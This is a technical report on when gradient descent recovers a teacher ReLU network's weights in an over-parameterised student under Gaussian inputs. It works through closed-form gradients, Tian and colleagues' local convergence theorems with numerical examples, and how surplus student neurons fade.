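# How gradient descent recovers a teacher network's weights when the student has more neurons than it needs: assumptions and proofs

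## The setting, and what it means to recover the teacher

A neural network with one hidden layer computes a weighted sum of simple functions, one for each hidden neuron. Each neuron takes the inner product of the input x, a list of d numbers, with its own weight vector, applies a fixed nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by its fan-out weight. Most of the literature on this subject uses the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, [z]_+ = max(0, z), as the nonlinear function. A ReLU neuron outputs zero on one half of the input space and a linear function of the input on the other half.

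The teacher–student setting has two networks of this form. The teacher has fixed weights and produces the labels. The student starts from other weights, usually random ones, and gradient descent changes them step by step to bring the student's outputs closer to the teacher's. Individual hidden neurons are also called students and teachers, so a student w_i may lie close to a teacher v_l. A student network with more hidden neurons than the teacher can match the teacher's outputs in many ways. The proofs in this report concern whether gradient descent nevertheless brings student neurons to the teacher's weight vectors.

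The teacher-student setting predates the popularity of ReLUs. Tian (2017), in *An Analytical Formula of Population Gradient for two-layered ReLU network*, cites a 1996 analysis by Saad and Solla, who used orthonormal teachers and the Gaussian error function as the nonlinearity.

### The two networks and the loss

Write the m students as w_1, …, w_m with fan-out weights a_1, …, a_m, and the k teachers as v_1, …, v_k:

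```
student:   f(x)  = a_1 [w_1·x]_+ + … + a_m [w_m·x]_+
teacher:   f*(x) = [v_1·x]_+ + … + [v_k·x]_+
loss:      L = ½ E ( f(x) − f*(x) )²
step:      w_i  ←  w_i − η ∂L/∂w_i
```

There are no bias terms. The teacher's fan-out weights are all 1, which loses no generality as long as they are positive, because a positive factor can move inside the ReLU. E denotes the average over inputs whose d coordinates are independent standard normal variables, so L is a population loss, which measures the error over the whole input distribution rather than a finite sample. The learning rate is η. Some proofs hold every a_i at 1 and train only the w_i, others train both layers, and a few tie a_i to the length ‖w_i‖.

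The student has exact width if m = k and is over-parameterised if m > k. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) distinguishes the two cases by the functions the student can represent. A student of exact width can represent the same functions as the teacher network, and a wider student can represent all of those and more.

The teacher's weights are known, so we can check whether training found them, which we cannot do with real data because nobody knows the right weights. Zero loss is also attainable, so if the student fails to reach it, the cause is training, not capacity. Tian, Jiang and colleagues (2019) add in *Luck Matters* that a teacher amounts to a dataset of infinite size, which separates the effects of limited data from those of the target's structure, and that a student whose weights converge to the teacher's will automatically generalise. However, the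 setting is artificial, since real inputs are not Gaussian and real labels do not come from a small ReLU network.

Even so, the problem is hard. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) proved that gradient descent can get stuck at positive loss in spurious local minima when the student has exactly as many neurons as the teacher. In *How Gradient Descent Balances Features*, Zhu, Liu and Cevher (2025) surveyed what had been proved about gradient descent starting far from the solution and found only special cases, with either one teacher neuron or two teacher neurons and two student neurons.

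### What can be recovered at all

No procedure that uses only the teacher's outputs can recover its weights completely. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the output, and neither does multiplying w_i by a positive number and dividing a_i by the same number, because positive factors pass through a ReLU unchanged. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) call a network's parameters identifiable if these two changes are the only ones that preserve its function, and they prove that almost every ReLU architecture has an open set of such parameters. The parameters of an over-parameterised student that has fitted its teacher are never in that set, because its extra neurons can vary without changing the function.

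A neuron's contribution depends only on the product a_i‖w_i‖ and the direction of w_i, as *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections* (Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) explains. When the fan-out weights are positive, we can therefore remove the scaling freedom by using a_i w_i as the vector to compare with a teacher neuron.

Over-parameterisation also lets several students share one teacher. A student at 0.3v and another at 0.7v together compute exactly what one teacher v computes. Recovery therefore has to mean that every teacher direction has at least one student on it, and that the vectors a_i w_i of the students on that direction add up to the teacher's weight vector. A surplus student, one the representation could do without, may either take a share or drop to zero. *How Does Gradient Descent Learn Features* (2024) has a theorem of this form for a regularised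 training procedure. As the error goes to zero, each student either aligns with some teacher or vanishes.

Several students can end up sharing a teacher, or one student can end up matching it alone, even from the same starting function. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (Wang, 2026) considers a single teacher and eight students that all start in the same direction, each contributing one eighth. If all eight have the same balance between input weight and fan-out weight, they rotate toward the teacher's direction together and keep their equal shares. If one student starts with a much larger fan-out weight and a correspondingly shorter input vector, and the other seven have the opposite imbalance, that student ends up matching the whole teacher and the contributions of the other seven go to zero. The two runs start with the same function and also agree with each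 other at the end. A definition of recovery that required one student per teacher would count the first run as a failure, which seems wrong.

### Does zero loss imply recovery?

Lin, Li and Wu (2024), in *Exploring Neural Network Landscapes*, prove that when the teacher neurons are orthonormal (unit length and mutually at right angles) and all fan-out weights equal 1, every student neuron at zero loss is either zero or a positive multiple of a single teacher neuron. The multiples belonging to each teacher neuron add up to 1.

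The proof takes the teachers to be the first k coordinate vectors e_1, …, e_k and needs only well-chosen inputs. At zero loss, the student and teacher networks agree on every input.

- On the input −e_1 the teacher network outputs 0, so no student has a negative first coordinate. On e_1 it outputs 1, so the students' first coordinates add up to 1. The same goes for each of the k teacher coordinates.
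- On ±e_j with j greater than k the teacher network outputs 0 both times, so every student's j-th coordinate is zero.
- Suppose some student had two positive coordinates, say the first and the second. Tilt the input e_1 slightly away from e_2. The teacher network responds only to the first coordinate. The student in question loses a little output because of its second coordinate, and no other student can make up the difference, since none has a negative second coordinate. The outputs disagree, which is a contradiction.

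Without orthogonality the implication can fail. Zhou, Ge and Jin (2021), in *A Local Convergence Theory for Mildly Over-Parameterized Two-Layer Neural Network*, observed that a ReLU student may match no teacher even at zero loss. Their counterexample uses teachers that sum to zero. For example, the teachers can be three unit vectors in the plane at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, with the students at the three opposite vectors. Because [z]_+ − [−z]_+ = z, the difference between the two networks is the linear function (v_1 + v_2 + v_3)·x = 0. The loss is therefore zero, although every student is 60 degrees from the nearest teacher.

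Zhou and colleagues show that this cannot happen when the activation is the absolute value |z| instead of the ReLU. At zero loss, every student neuron then lies along some teacher neuron, counting w and −w as one direction because |w·x| is the same for both. The result also needs non-negative fan-out weights. Otherwise two student neurons could share any direction and cancel each other.

The two activations are closely related, since a ReLU is half an absolute value plus half a linear function. Averaged over Gaussian inputs, the two halves do not interact, and Zimmermann and colleagues write the ReLU loss as a sum:

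```
L  =  (loss of the absolute-value parts)  +  ⅛ ‖ Σ_i a_i w_i − Σ_l v_l ‖²
```

The two terms determine exactly when a student network can reach zero loss without recovering the teachers. Assume positive fan-out weights and no two teachers on the same line. If the first term is zero, all students lie on the teachers' lines, with the right total length on each line, though some may point backwards. Let q_l be the fraction of the student length on teacher l's line that points backwards. The second term is zero only if q_1 v_1 + … + q_k v_k = 0. If the teachers are linearly independent, or all lie strictly on one side of some hyperplane through the origin, this forces every q_l to be zero. Many convergence proofs assume orthogonal teachers, which are linearly independent, so the same assumption also guarantees that a student network with zero loss has found the teachers, though this usually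 goes unmentioned.

### The gradient in closed form

What makes the Gaussian setting tractable is that the averages in the gradient have exact formulas. Hold all fan-out weights at 1 for the moment. When one multiplies out the square in the loss, every term is an average of a product of two ReLUs,

```
K(w, v) = E [w·x]_+ [v·x]_+
```

Only the part of x in the plane of w and v matters, and in that plane the average is a short integral in polar coordinates. Let θ be the angle between w and v. Both neurons are active on a wedge of angle π − θ, the squared radius averages 2, and integrating the product of the two cosines over the wedge gives

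```
K(w, v) = ‖w‖ ‖v‖ ( sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ ) / (2π)
```

Cho and Saul (2009) derived this function, up to a constant factor, in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*. They wanted a similarity measure for support vector machines that would imitate a very wide network.

The gradient follows by differentiating with respect to w. Changing w changes its length and its angle to v. The derivative of the bracket with respect to θ is −(π − θ) sin θ, because the two cosine terms cancel, and after collecting terms

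```
∂K/∂w = ( (π − θ) v + ‖v‖ sin θ · w/‖w‖ ) / (2π)
```

Tian obtained the same expression by averaging directly over the inputs on which both neurons are active. Safran and Shamir used it to write out the whole gradient for any number of students and teachers. With θ_il for the angle between student i and teacher l, and φ_ij for the angle between students i and j, the direction in which gradient descent moves student i is

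```
−∂L/∂w_i  =    Σ_l   (π − θ_il)/(2π) · v_l        (teachers pull)
             − Σ_j≠i (π − φ_ij)/(2π) · w_j        (other students push)
             − c_i w_i                            (along the student itself)

c_i = ½ + ( Σ_j≠i ‖w_j‖ sin φ_ij − Σ_l ‖v_l‖ sin θ_il ) / (2π ‖w_i‖)
```

The last term changes only the student's length, so all the turning comes from the first two lines. Teacher v_l pulls student w_i towards itself with weight (π − θ)/(2π), where θ is the angle between them. Every other student pushes w_i away with a weight given by the same formula, using its own angle to w_i. If the fan-out weights are not 1, each w_j in the sums is multiplied by a_j, and the whole expression is multiplied by a_i.

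The weight (π − θ)/(2π) is the gating overlap, the probability that both neurons are active on the same input. It equals 1/2 for two neurons in the same direction, 1/3 at 60 degrees, 1/4 at a right angle, and 0 only when the neurons point in opposite directions. The value at a right angle causes much of the difficulty in the proofs with several teachers. A teacher orthogonal to a student still pulls it half as hard as a teacher of the same length in the student's direction, so the problem does not split into separate problems even when the teachers are orthogonal.

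The gradient is undefined only at w_i = 0, where, as Tian notes, its limit depends on the direction from which the student approaches the origin. Proofs that start with student weight vectors close to zero have to keep them away from this point.

### One student, one teacher, one step

In an example with d = 2, the teacher is v = (1, 0) and the single student is w = (0.5, 0.866), which has length 1 and is at 60 degrees to the teacher. The gating overlap is 1/3, so the pull is (0.333, 0). The coefficient along the student is c = 0.5 − sin 60°/(2π) = 0.362, which contributes −0.362 w = (−0.181, −0.314). The direction of movement is the sum, (0.152, −0.314).

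With a learning rate of 0.5, the student moves to (0.576, 0.709). This rate is far larger than the proofs usually allow, but it makes the change easy to see. The student's angle to the teacher falls from 60 to 50.9 degrees, and the loss falls from 0.196 to 0.139.

The student's length has also fallen from 1 to 0.91, even though the teacher has length 1. At an angle θ of 60 degrees, the length that fits the teacher best is (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π, or about 0.61. Beyond that length the loss increases, so gradient descent shortens a student of length 1. The best length rises back to 1 as the angle falls to 0.

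If a second student is equal to the teacher, it pushes the first student with weight 1/3 along the same vector (1, 0), which cancels the teacher's pull. The sine terms also cancel, leaving only −½w, so the first student stays at 60 degrees and shrinks by a quarter in the same step. Whether a student turns towards a teacher therefore depends on how much of that teacher the other students already cover.

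### When the neurons hardly move

Many papers prove that gradient descent reaches zero training loss without recovering the teacher. In the neural tangent kernel regime, the network is so wide, or its starting weights so large, that each neuron needs to move only a tiny distance. The network then behaves almost like a linear function of its weights, and the optimisation problem becomes essentially convex. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the difference with 20 student neurons and 3 teacher neurons in the plane. In the kernel regime the students end close to where they began, pointing in all directions, whereas from a smaller initialisation they travel to the three teacher directions. Zero training loss in the kernel regime therefore doesn't imply recovery. This does not contradict the results above, which concern the population loss. A network that agrees with the teacher on every input has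 to bend exactly where the teacher bends, but one that agrees only on a finite sample can bend anywhere between the data points. Keeping the neurons in their random directions also requires a wider network. According to *How Does Gradient Descent Learn Features*, the number of fixed random neurons needed to reach error ε grows like (1/ε)^O(r), even if they already lie in the r-dimensional subspace that the teachers span. If training continues to move the neurons, a width that depends only on the teacher is enough to reach any target error.

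## Why a student that starts near a teacher turns towards it

In the closed-form gradient, every teacher attracts each student and the other students repel it, so a student does not necessarily move straight towards the nearest teacher. With only one student w and one teacher v, there is no such interference, and Tian proved in 2017 that gradient flow converges if ‖w − v‖ < ‖v‖ at the start, because the distance ‖w − v‖ keeps falling. If the student and teacher have the same length, this condition means that the starting angle between them is below 60 degrees. The same method was inconclusive for several neurons, and Tian's theorem for that case covers only orthonormal teachers and a symmetric start in which two numbers describe all the students.

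Two years later, in *Luck Matters*, Tian and colleagues proved a result for several students by assuming that different teachers are rarely active on the same inputs, instead of requiring symmetry. The argument in this section originated in their Theorem 4. Later proofs use weaker assumptions, but Theorem 4 shows most simply how the starting angle, weak interaction and the learning rate work together.

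### The assumptions

The student has exact width, m = k, and student w_j is paired with teacher v_j. All weight vectors have length 1 and all fan-out weights are 1. Let θ_j be the angle between w_j and v_j. The proof uses three gating overlaps, whose subscripts distinguish them from the input dimension d:

```
d_jl     overlap of student w_j and teacher v_l
d′_jl    overlap of student w_j and student w_l
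d°_jl    overlap of teacher v_j and teacher v_l
```

Each step changes student j by

```
w_j  ←  w_j + η P_j Σ_l ( d_jl v_l − d′_jl w_l )

P_j u = u − (w_j·u) w_j
```

The projection P_j removes the part of a vector that lies along w_j, so the student moves at right angles to its own weight vector. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- Every starting angle θ_j is at most θ0, which is below 90 degrees.
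- Overlaps satisfy a Lipschitz condition with constant K_d. If one of two neurons moves from u to u′, neither the old nor the new overlap is more than 1 + K_d‖u − u′‖ times the other.
- Interaction is weak: d°_jl ≤ ε_d d°_jj whenever j and l differ. The overlap between two teachers is at most a small fraction ε_d of a teacher's overlap with itself.
- Expectations separate, which is what allows the update to contain only overlaps and weight vectors.

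### Separation of expectations costs nothing here

The exact pull of a teacher v on a student w is the average of x(v·x) over all inputs, with inputs counted as zero unless both neurons are active. Tian and colleagues assume that this average equals the probability that both neurons are active (the overlap) times the plain average of x(v·x) over all inputs. For standard normal inputs the plain average is v, so the pull becomes the overlap times v.

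Taken literally, the assumption is false, because a neuron is active on half of the input space and inputs from that half are not typical of the whole. But for bias-free ReLUs and Gaussian inputs, the assumption does not change the projected update. The exact average in this case is the gradient ∂K/∂w from the previous section, which *Globally Optimal Gradient Descent for a ConvNet with Gaussian Inputs* (Brutzkus and Globerson, 2017) also derives. It equals the overlap times v, plus a term along w. Separating the expectations drops only the term along w, which P_j removes anyway. The same happens to the push from every other student.

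To see why the dropped term points along w, let g(x) be the teacher's output [v·x]_+ on inputs where the student is active, and zero elsewhere. For standard normal x, the average of x·g(x) equals the average gradient of g. The gradient is v wherever both neurons are active, which contributes the overlap times v to the average. The dropped term is the rest of the average, and it comes from the jump in g at the student's boundary, the plane w·x = 0. The gradient of a jump across that plane is perpendicular to it, so it points along w.

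The argument also holds for other rotation-invariant input distributions. Tian showed that the average still has one part along v and one along w. The coefficient of v remains proportional to the gating overlap, so the only change is a constant factor, which adjusting the learning rate can offset.

### Why the projection is needed

Tian and colleagues justify the projection by the fact that multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged. The length of w_j alone therefore contains no information about the teacher.

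The proof also needs the projection to keep the students' lengths fixed. Student w_l cancels the pull of teacher v_l on the other students only if it has nearly the same direction and the same length as v_l. Without the projection, the lengths change. For example, the student in the one-step example of the previous section shrank. If other neurons had been present, part of its teacher's pull would have remained uncancelled and turned the other students.

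Training produces such a projection automatically when the network normalises its neurons. Suppose the loss depends only on the direction of w, so that L(cw) = L(w) for every positive c. Differentiating with respect to c at c = 1 gives w·∇L = 0, so the gradient is perpendicular to w. Arora, Li and Lyu (2018) used this fact in *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization* to analyse batch normalisation, which rescales a neuron's input w·x to mean zero and variance one. They also showed that every finite step lengthens w slightly, which does not happen in gradient flow. For Gaussian inputs and no bias, w·x already has mean zero, and its variance is ‖w‖². Batch normalisation over the whole input distribution therefore just divides w·x by ‖w‖, and when ‖w‖ = 1 the gradient is exactly the projected one.

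Tian and colleagues credit a similar technique to *Gradient Descent Learns One-hidden-layer CNN* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017). That paper trained a small convolutional student with weight normalisation, which separates the length of a weight vector from its direction. It proved that training from a random start can lead to either the teacher's parameters or a spurious local minimum, each with constant probability, so normalisation alone doesn't guarantee recovery.

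Because of the projection, Theorem 4 concerns only directions. It takes the lengths to be right from the start.

### One step of one student

The proof measures progress by sin θ_j, the length of the part of w_j perpendicular to v_j. Three things contribute to the update of w_j: its own teacher, the student itself, and the other teacher–student pairs.

The projection removes the student's own term, d′_jj w_j. The student's own teacher contributes η d_jj (v_j − cos θ_j w_j). The v_j term has no part perpendicular to v_j, and the −cos θ_j w_j term shortens the perpendicular part of w_j proportionally. With no other neurons, the step would multiply that perpendicular part by exactly 1 − η d_jj cos θ_j.

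In the 60-degree example with η = 0.5, the overlap is 1/3 and the cosine is 1/2, so the factor is 0.917. The angle falls to 51.8 degrees, whereas it would fall to 50.9 degrees without the projection, and the length rises to 1.01.

For every other pair l, what remains is the difference between the teacher's pull and the student's push:

```
d_jl v_l − d′_jl w_l  =  d_jl (v_l − w_l)  +  (d_jl − d′_jl) w_l
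```

If w_l equals v_l, this difference is zero, which is the cancellation from the previous section. If w_l is only near v_l, the Lipschitz condition bounds the change in overlap, and the difference has length at most (1 + K_d) d_jl ‖v_l − w_l‖. The remaining steps rewrite this bound in terms of sines and d_jj.

For unit vectors, ‖v_l − w_l‖ = 2 sin(θ_l/2) = sin θ_l / cos(θ_l/2), which is at most sin θ_l / cos(θ0/2).

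To bound d_jl, replace student w_j by its teacher v_j. By the Lipschitz condition this costs at most a factor 1 + 2K_d sin(θ0/2). The overlap is now between two teachers, so weak interaction bounds it by ε_d d°_jj. Going back from d°_jj to d_jj costs the same factor again. Together,

```
sin θ_j (new)  ≤  (1 − η d_jj cos θ_j) sin θ_j  +  η ε_d M_d d_jj Σ_l≠j sin θ_l

M_d = (1 + K_d) (1 + 2K_d sin(θ0/2))² / cos(θ0/2)
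```

To get the actual sine, we divide by the new length of w_j. A step at right angles to a vector never shortens it, so the sine is no larger than if we had divided by the old length.

The bound overestimates the effect of the other pairs because it adds up the lengths of their contributions, as if all of them pushed w_j directly away from v_j. But some would cancel, and others would point in harmless directions.

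### All students together

The inequality for student j contains the sines of all the other students, so no student can be treated alone. The induction therefore follows the largest sine. Suppose that after t steps every sine is at most s, where s ≤ sin θ0. Replacing all the sines on the right-hand side by s gives

```
sin θ_j (new)  ≤  ( 1 − η d_jj [ cos θ_j − (k − 1) ε_d M_d ] ) s
               ≤  ( 1 − η d_jj γ ) s

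γ = cos θ0 − (k − 1) ε_d M_d
```

If γ is positive, every sine is now below s. The angles are therefore still at most θ0, all the constants remain valid, and the same reasoning applies to the next step. If d̄ is a positive lower bound on every d_jj, then after t steps no sine exceeds (1 − η d̄ γ)^t sin θ0. This bound goes to zero geometrically, so every student converges to its own teacher.

The argument restricts the learning rate η in two ways. First, we can replace sin θ_j by s only if 1 − η d_jj cos θ_j is not negative. Second, a step must not carry a student past 90 degrees, because an angle and its supplement have the same sine. Both conditions hold when η d_jj ≤ 1 and γ > 0. The overlap d_jj is a probability, so any η up to 1 is small enough if the student is rescaled to length 1 after each step.

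In γ, the cosine of the starting angle θ0 represents the pull of a student's own teacher, and (k − 1) ε_d M_d is the most that the other k − 1 pairs can oppose that pull. A larger θ0 weakens the pull by lowering the cosine and increases the possible opposition by raising M_d.

### A sign in the printed theorem

Tian and colleagues print the constant in the convergence rate as

```
d̄ = [ 1 + 2K_d sin(θ0/2) ] · min_j d°_jj
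```

The plus sign looks like a misprint. The induction requires a lower bound on d_jj, and the Lipschitz condition gives one with a minus sign. In the Gaussian case, a teacher's overlap with itself is 1/2, the largest possible, so the printed d̄ would exceed every possible overlap. Theorem 5 of the same paper, which extends the result to students with surplus neurons, has the minus sign.

With the minus sign, d̄ is positive only if 2K_d sin(θ0/2) is below 1. Dividing by 1 + 2K_d sin(θ0/2) instead avoids this restriction and is also valid under the Lipschitz condition. Either correction affects only the guaranteed speed. The students still converge to their teachers, because the condition γ > 0 does not involve d̄.

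### Numbers for two teachers

Suppose k = 2, ε_d = 0.05, K_d = 1, the self-overlap is 1/2 and the learning rate is 0.1. The first student is 30 degrees from its teacher, and the second is 20 degrees from its own. In units of η d_jj, the pull of the first student's teacher reduces the sine of that student's angle by cos 30° · sin 30° = 0.433. The second pair can add at most 0.05 · 4.77 · sin 20° = 0.082 to the sine, so the teacher's pull is at least five times as large.

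The table gives the constants for different values of θ0, using the minus sign in d̄. The last column is the number of steps after which the theorem guarantees that the bound on the sines has halved.

| θ0 | M_d | γ | Steps to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 2.77 | 0.85 | 20 |
| 30° | 4.77 | 0.63 | 46 |
| 45° | 6.75 | 0.37 | 160 |
| 60° | 9.24 | 0.04 | no guarantee |

At 60 degrees, γ is barely positive, but d̄ with the minus sign is zero. The version with division gives about 730 steps. Beyond about 61 degrees, γ is negative and the theorem does not apply. The condition also quickly becomes harder to satisfy as the number of teachers grows. At θ0 = 30°, it holds for up to four teachers and fails for five. With the printed plus sign, the theorem would give a halving in 15 steps at 30 degrees instead of 46.

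These values of K_d and ε_d are illustrative, and bias-free ReLUs with Gaussian inputs cannot have both. If ε_d is 0.05, the overlap between two neurons is so small that turning one of them slightly changes the overlap by a large fraction, so K_d would have to be above 6. A K_d that large makes γ negative in every row of the table. Whether ε_d is ever small in a realistic network is a separate question.

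### Why convergence speeds up near the teacher

A student's own teacher reduces the sine of the angle θ_j between them at a rate of d_jj cos θ_j, and both factors grow as the student approaches. For Gaussian inputs, the overlap d_jj is (π − θ_j)/(2π). With a step size of η = 0.1 and no other neurons, the perpendicular part of the student shrinks by 0.5% per step at 80 degrees, 1.7% at 60, 3.6% at 30 and 5% close to the teacher.

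Progress looks slow at large angles partly because it is measured by the sine of the angle, which hardly changes near 90 degrees even when the angle does. In gradient flow, the angle θ falls at the rate (π − θ) sin θ/(2π), which is 1/4 at 90 degrees.

The interaction also weakens. Once every student is within 10 degrees of its teacher, applying the theorem again with θ0 = 10° lowers M_d from 4.77 to 2.77 in the example above. Du and colleagues found a similar pattern in their convolutional network, where gradient descent starts slowly and converges much faster after several iterations.

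Tian and colleagues describe a winner-take-all effect, in which a student that starts with a large overlap with one teacher quickly converges to it. They expect convergence near the teacher to be super-linear, but this is too strong for the Gaussian case, at least with a fixed learning rate η. Without interaction, the convergence factor per step levels off at 1 − η/2, so the final approach is geometric, though with a better ratio than at the start.

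### How much depends on the starting angle

Theorem 4 is a local result because it requires every student to start within θ0 of its own teacher. Tian (2019), in *Over-parameterization as a Catalyst for Better Generalization of Deep ReLU Network*, acknowledges this and replaces the assumptions with much weaker ones. In this follow-up, if the gradient is zero at every data point and some mild conditions hold, each teacher has a student aligned with it, wherever the students started. But training may never reach that state, so the follow-up does not replace the convergence argument.

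Experiments suggest that, outside the idealised setting, a student's success rate can depend strongly on its starting angle. In *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026) trained a single ReLU student with a bias on finite data from a single teacher. Students that began too far from the teacher rotated away from it until all the data lay on one side of their boundary. With infinite Gaussian data and a fan-out weight always set to its best value, the same kind of student reached the teacher from every start, though some took long detours that would have failed on bounded data.

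For two teachers and two students with Gaussian inputs and no biases, the condition on the starting angle is unnecessary if the teachers are at most 90 degrees apart. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that gradient flow then recovers both teachers from almost every start. The paper does not project the gradient, but its equation for a student's direction has the same form as in Theorem 4, divided by the student's length.

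However, if both students start with very short weight vectors of similar length, neither can cancel a teacher's pull on the other. Both then turn first towards the direction halfway between the teachers, unless one starts close to the exact opposite of that direction. With orthogonal teachers, even a student that starts 5 degrees from its teacher first turns away until the angle is nearly 45 degrees. The two students separate only after their weight vectors have grown.

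## What happens to the students that are not needed

Theorem 4 pairs every student with a teacher. An over-parameterised network has another m − k students with no matching teacher, and a proof must account for them because they can move the matched students away from their teachers. Suppose the only teacher is v = (1, 0) and one student already equals it, with fan-out weight 1. Add a surplus student w_2 = (0, 1) with fan-out weight 0.4. The gating overlap at a right angle is 1/4, so the surplus student pushes the matched one along −w_2 with strength 0.4 · 1/4 = 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.1, a single step turns the matched student 0.6 degrees away from the teacher.

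In the same step, the surplus student's fan-out weight falls from 0.4 to 0.38. The effects of the teacher and the matched student on that weight cancel, leaving only the surplus student's own contribution to the error, which shrinks the weight. The cancellation also keeps the surplus student from turning. If this continued, the disturbance would fade and the surplus student would end up near where it began, contributing nothing. Theorem 5 of *Luck Matters* gives conditions under which this happens.

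### What Theorem 5 assumes

The network may have several outputs, so each student now has a fan-out vector a_j, and each teacher a fan-out vector a°_l. Both layers train:

```
w_j  ←  w_j + η P_j [ Σ_l (a_j·a°_l) d_jl v_l  −  Σ_l (a_j·a_l) d′_jl w_l ]
a_j  ←  a_j + η     [ Σ_l K(w_j, v_l) a°_l     −  Σ_l K(w_j, w_l) a_l     ]
```

The sums with v_l and a°_l run over the k teachers, and the others run over all m students. K is the average product of two activations, as defined in the first section. The hidden-layer update is the same as in Theorem 4, except that fan-out vectors now multiply every pull and push. A student whose fan-out vector is close to zero therefore barely moves and barely affects the other students.

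Tian and colleagues assume that k of the students each start within θ0 of their own teacher. They also assume that the k teachers and the starting positions of the m − k surplus students interact weakly, meaning that for any two of these vectors, both the gating overlap and K are at most a small fraction ε of a neuron's value with itself. If a certain constant γ is positive, the k matched students converge to their teachers in both layers, and the fan-out vectors of the surplus students go to zero geometrically.

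The printed theorem differs from its proof in two ways. It gives the hidden-layer update without the projection P_j, but the proof covers only the projected update. The theorem also mentions only the starting angles of the matched students, whereas the proof requires their fan-out vectors to start reasonably close to the teachers' as well. This is because the update multiplies the pull of a student's own teacher by a_j·a°_j, so a negative product moves the student away from that teacher.

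### A circular induction

The three parts of the argument depend on each other. The surplus students' fan-out vectors shrink only if the neurons stay well separated, which happens only if the surplus students don't move far. Those students stop moving only because their fan-out vectors shrink. Tian and colleagues therefore prove all three parts together, one step at a time.

The proof treats all m students alike by giving each surplus student an imaginary teacher at the student's own starting position, with a fan-out vector of zero. Because their fan-out is zero, the imaginary teachers don't change the labels, and every student now has a target in the output layer.

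By the first lemma, if the neurons are separated at step t, the output layer contracts at step t + 1. Each student's error a_j − a°_j is multiplied by 1 − ηK(w_j, w_j), apart from small corrections. One correction comes from the remaining angle between a matched student and its teacher. The rest come from the other students and carry a factor ε. For unit-length neurons and Gaussian inputs, K(w_j, w_j) is 1/2, so with η = 0.1 and no corrections, a surplus fan-out vector shrinks by 5% per step and halves in 14 steps.

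The second lemma concerns the hidden layer. For a matched student, the bound from Theorem 4 acquires a new last line:

```
sin θ_j (new)  ≤  (1 − η d_jj ‖a_j‖² cos θ_j) sin θ_j
                  + η ε M d_jj ‖a_j‖ Σ_matched ‖a_l‖ sin θ_l
                  + η ε M d_jj ‖a_j‖ Σ_surplus ‖a_l‖
```

M stands for constants like M_d in Theorem 4. The last line contains no sine, so it does not shrink just because the matched students approach their teachers. It also goes to zero, but because the output layer contracts. If the surplus fan-out vectors stayed at a fixed length, the bound would never reach zero.

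The same lemma bounds the total distance a surplus student moves. The length of each step is proportional to the student's fan-out length and to the errors remaining elsewhere in the network. If both are multiplied by 0.97 at each step, every step is 0.97² times as long as the one before. A surplus student whose first step has length 0.002 then moves at most 0.002/(1 − 0.97²) ≈ 0.034 during training, or about 2 degrees.

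The third lemma shows that the neurons are still separated at step t + 1, so the first lemma applies again. The matched students have moved closer to their teachers and the surplus students are still near their starting positions, so by the Lipschitz condition no overlap can have grown by more than a constant factor.

### The cost of each extra student

The number of surplus students enters through the total disturbance that a student can receive:

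```
matched student:   B_u = (k − 1) M_uu + (m − k) M_ur
surplus student:   B_r = (k − 1) M_ru + (m − k) M_rr

hidden layer:      γ ≤ (A − Δ) cos θ0 − ε (A + Δ) max(B_u, B_r)
output layer:      γ ≤ 1 − κ − ε max(B′_u, B′_r)
```

A is the length of the teachers' fan-out vectors, taken here to be equal, and Δ is the largest starting error in the matched students' fan-out vectors. The constant κ comes from the starting angles and vanishes with θ0. B′ is the same sum with the output layer's constants. (The paper prints both conditions with ≥. But γ is a guaranteed rate of progress, so it cannot exceed the right-hand sides.)

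Every M is at least 1, so B_u is at least m − 1, and γ can be positive only if ε is below 1/(m − 1). With 20 teachers and 40 students, no two neurons may overlap by more than about 2.6% of a neuron's overlap with itself. With 200 students, the limit is 0.5%. A wider student network is more likely to have some student near each teacher, but this condition becomes harder to meet as students are added. The assumptions also forbid a surplus student from starting near a teacher, though this becomes likely in a wide, randomly initialized network. Tian and colleagues expect two students near the same teacher to converge to it together, but leave the proof to future work.

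They also suggest that random initialisation naturally leads to weak interaction, because random vectors are often nearly orthogonal. But near-orthogonality doesn't make the interaction weak for bias-free ReLUs with Gaussian inputs. Two orthogonal neurons have half the gating overlap of a neuron with itself, so ε is at least 1/2 and the condition fails with three or more student neurons.

### Experiments on matching

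To test Theorem 5, Tian and colleagues used a teacher network with 10 inputs, 20 hidden neurons and 30 outputs, and student networks with 2, 5 and 10 times as many hidden neurons. The inputs were Gaussian noise. Each of the first 20 student neurons started at p_W times a teacher's weight vector plus a random vector of length 1, all rescaled to length 1. A p_W of 2, for instance, would put a student roughly 27 degrees from its teacher. The fan-out vectors started the same way, with a second factor, p_V. The surplus students started at random. Tian and colleagues repeated each run with 32 random seeds.

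The closer the 20 students started to their teachers, the faster the surplus fan-out vectors shrank and the less the runs varied. When the hidden layer started close to the teachers, a clear gap opened during training between the fan-out lengths of matched and surplus students, even if all the lengths were similar at first. A close start in the output layer made the gap larger from the beginning, but it did not help the gap widen during training if the hidden layer started far from the teachers.

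This matches the order of events in the proof, but the proof's conditions are not met. Random directions overlap as much on average as orthogonal ones, so bias-free networks of these widths would exceed the permitted ε by a factor of about 20 to 100. The mechanism seems to work far outside the range in which the theorem guarantees it.

*On Learnability via Gradient Method for Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Akiyama and Suzuki, 2021) illustrates the same pattern in two dimensions, where students that start near a teacher approach it and distant ones vanish. In another experiment, with 100 training samples in five dimensions, 100 students recovered the target function well, but 5 students did not reach the global optimum. The paper's recovery result is for regularised training, however, and a penalty on the weights can make idle students vanish even without the mechanism in Theorem 5.

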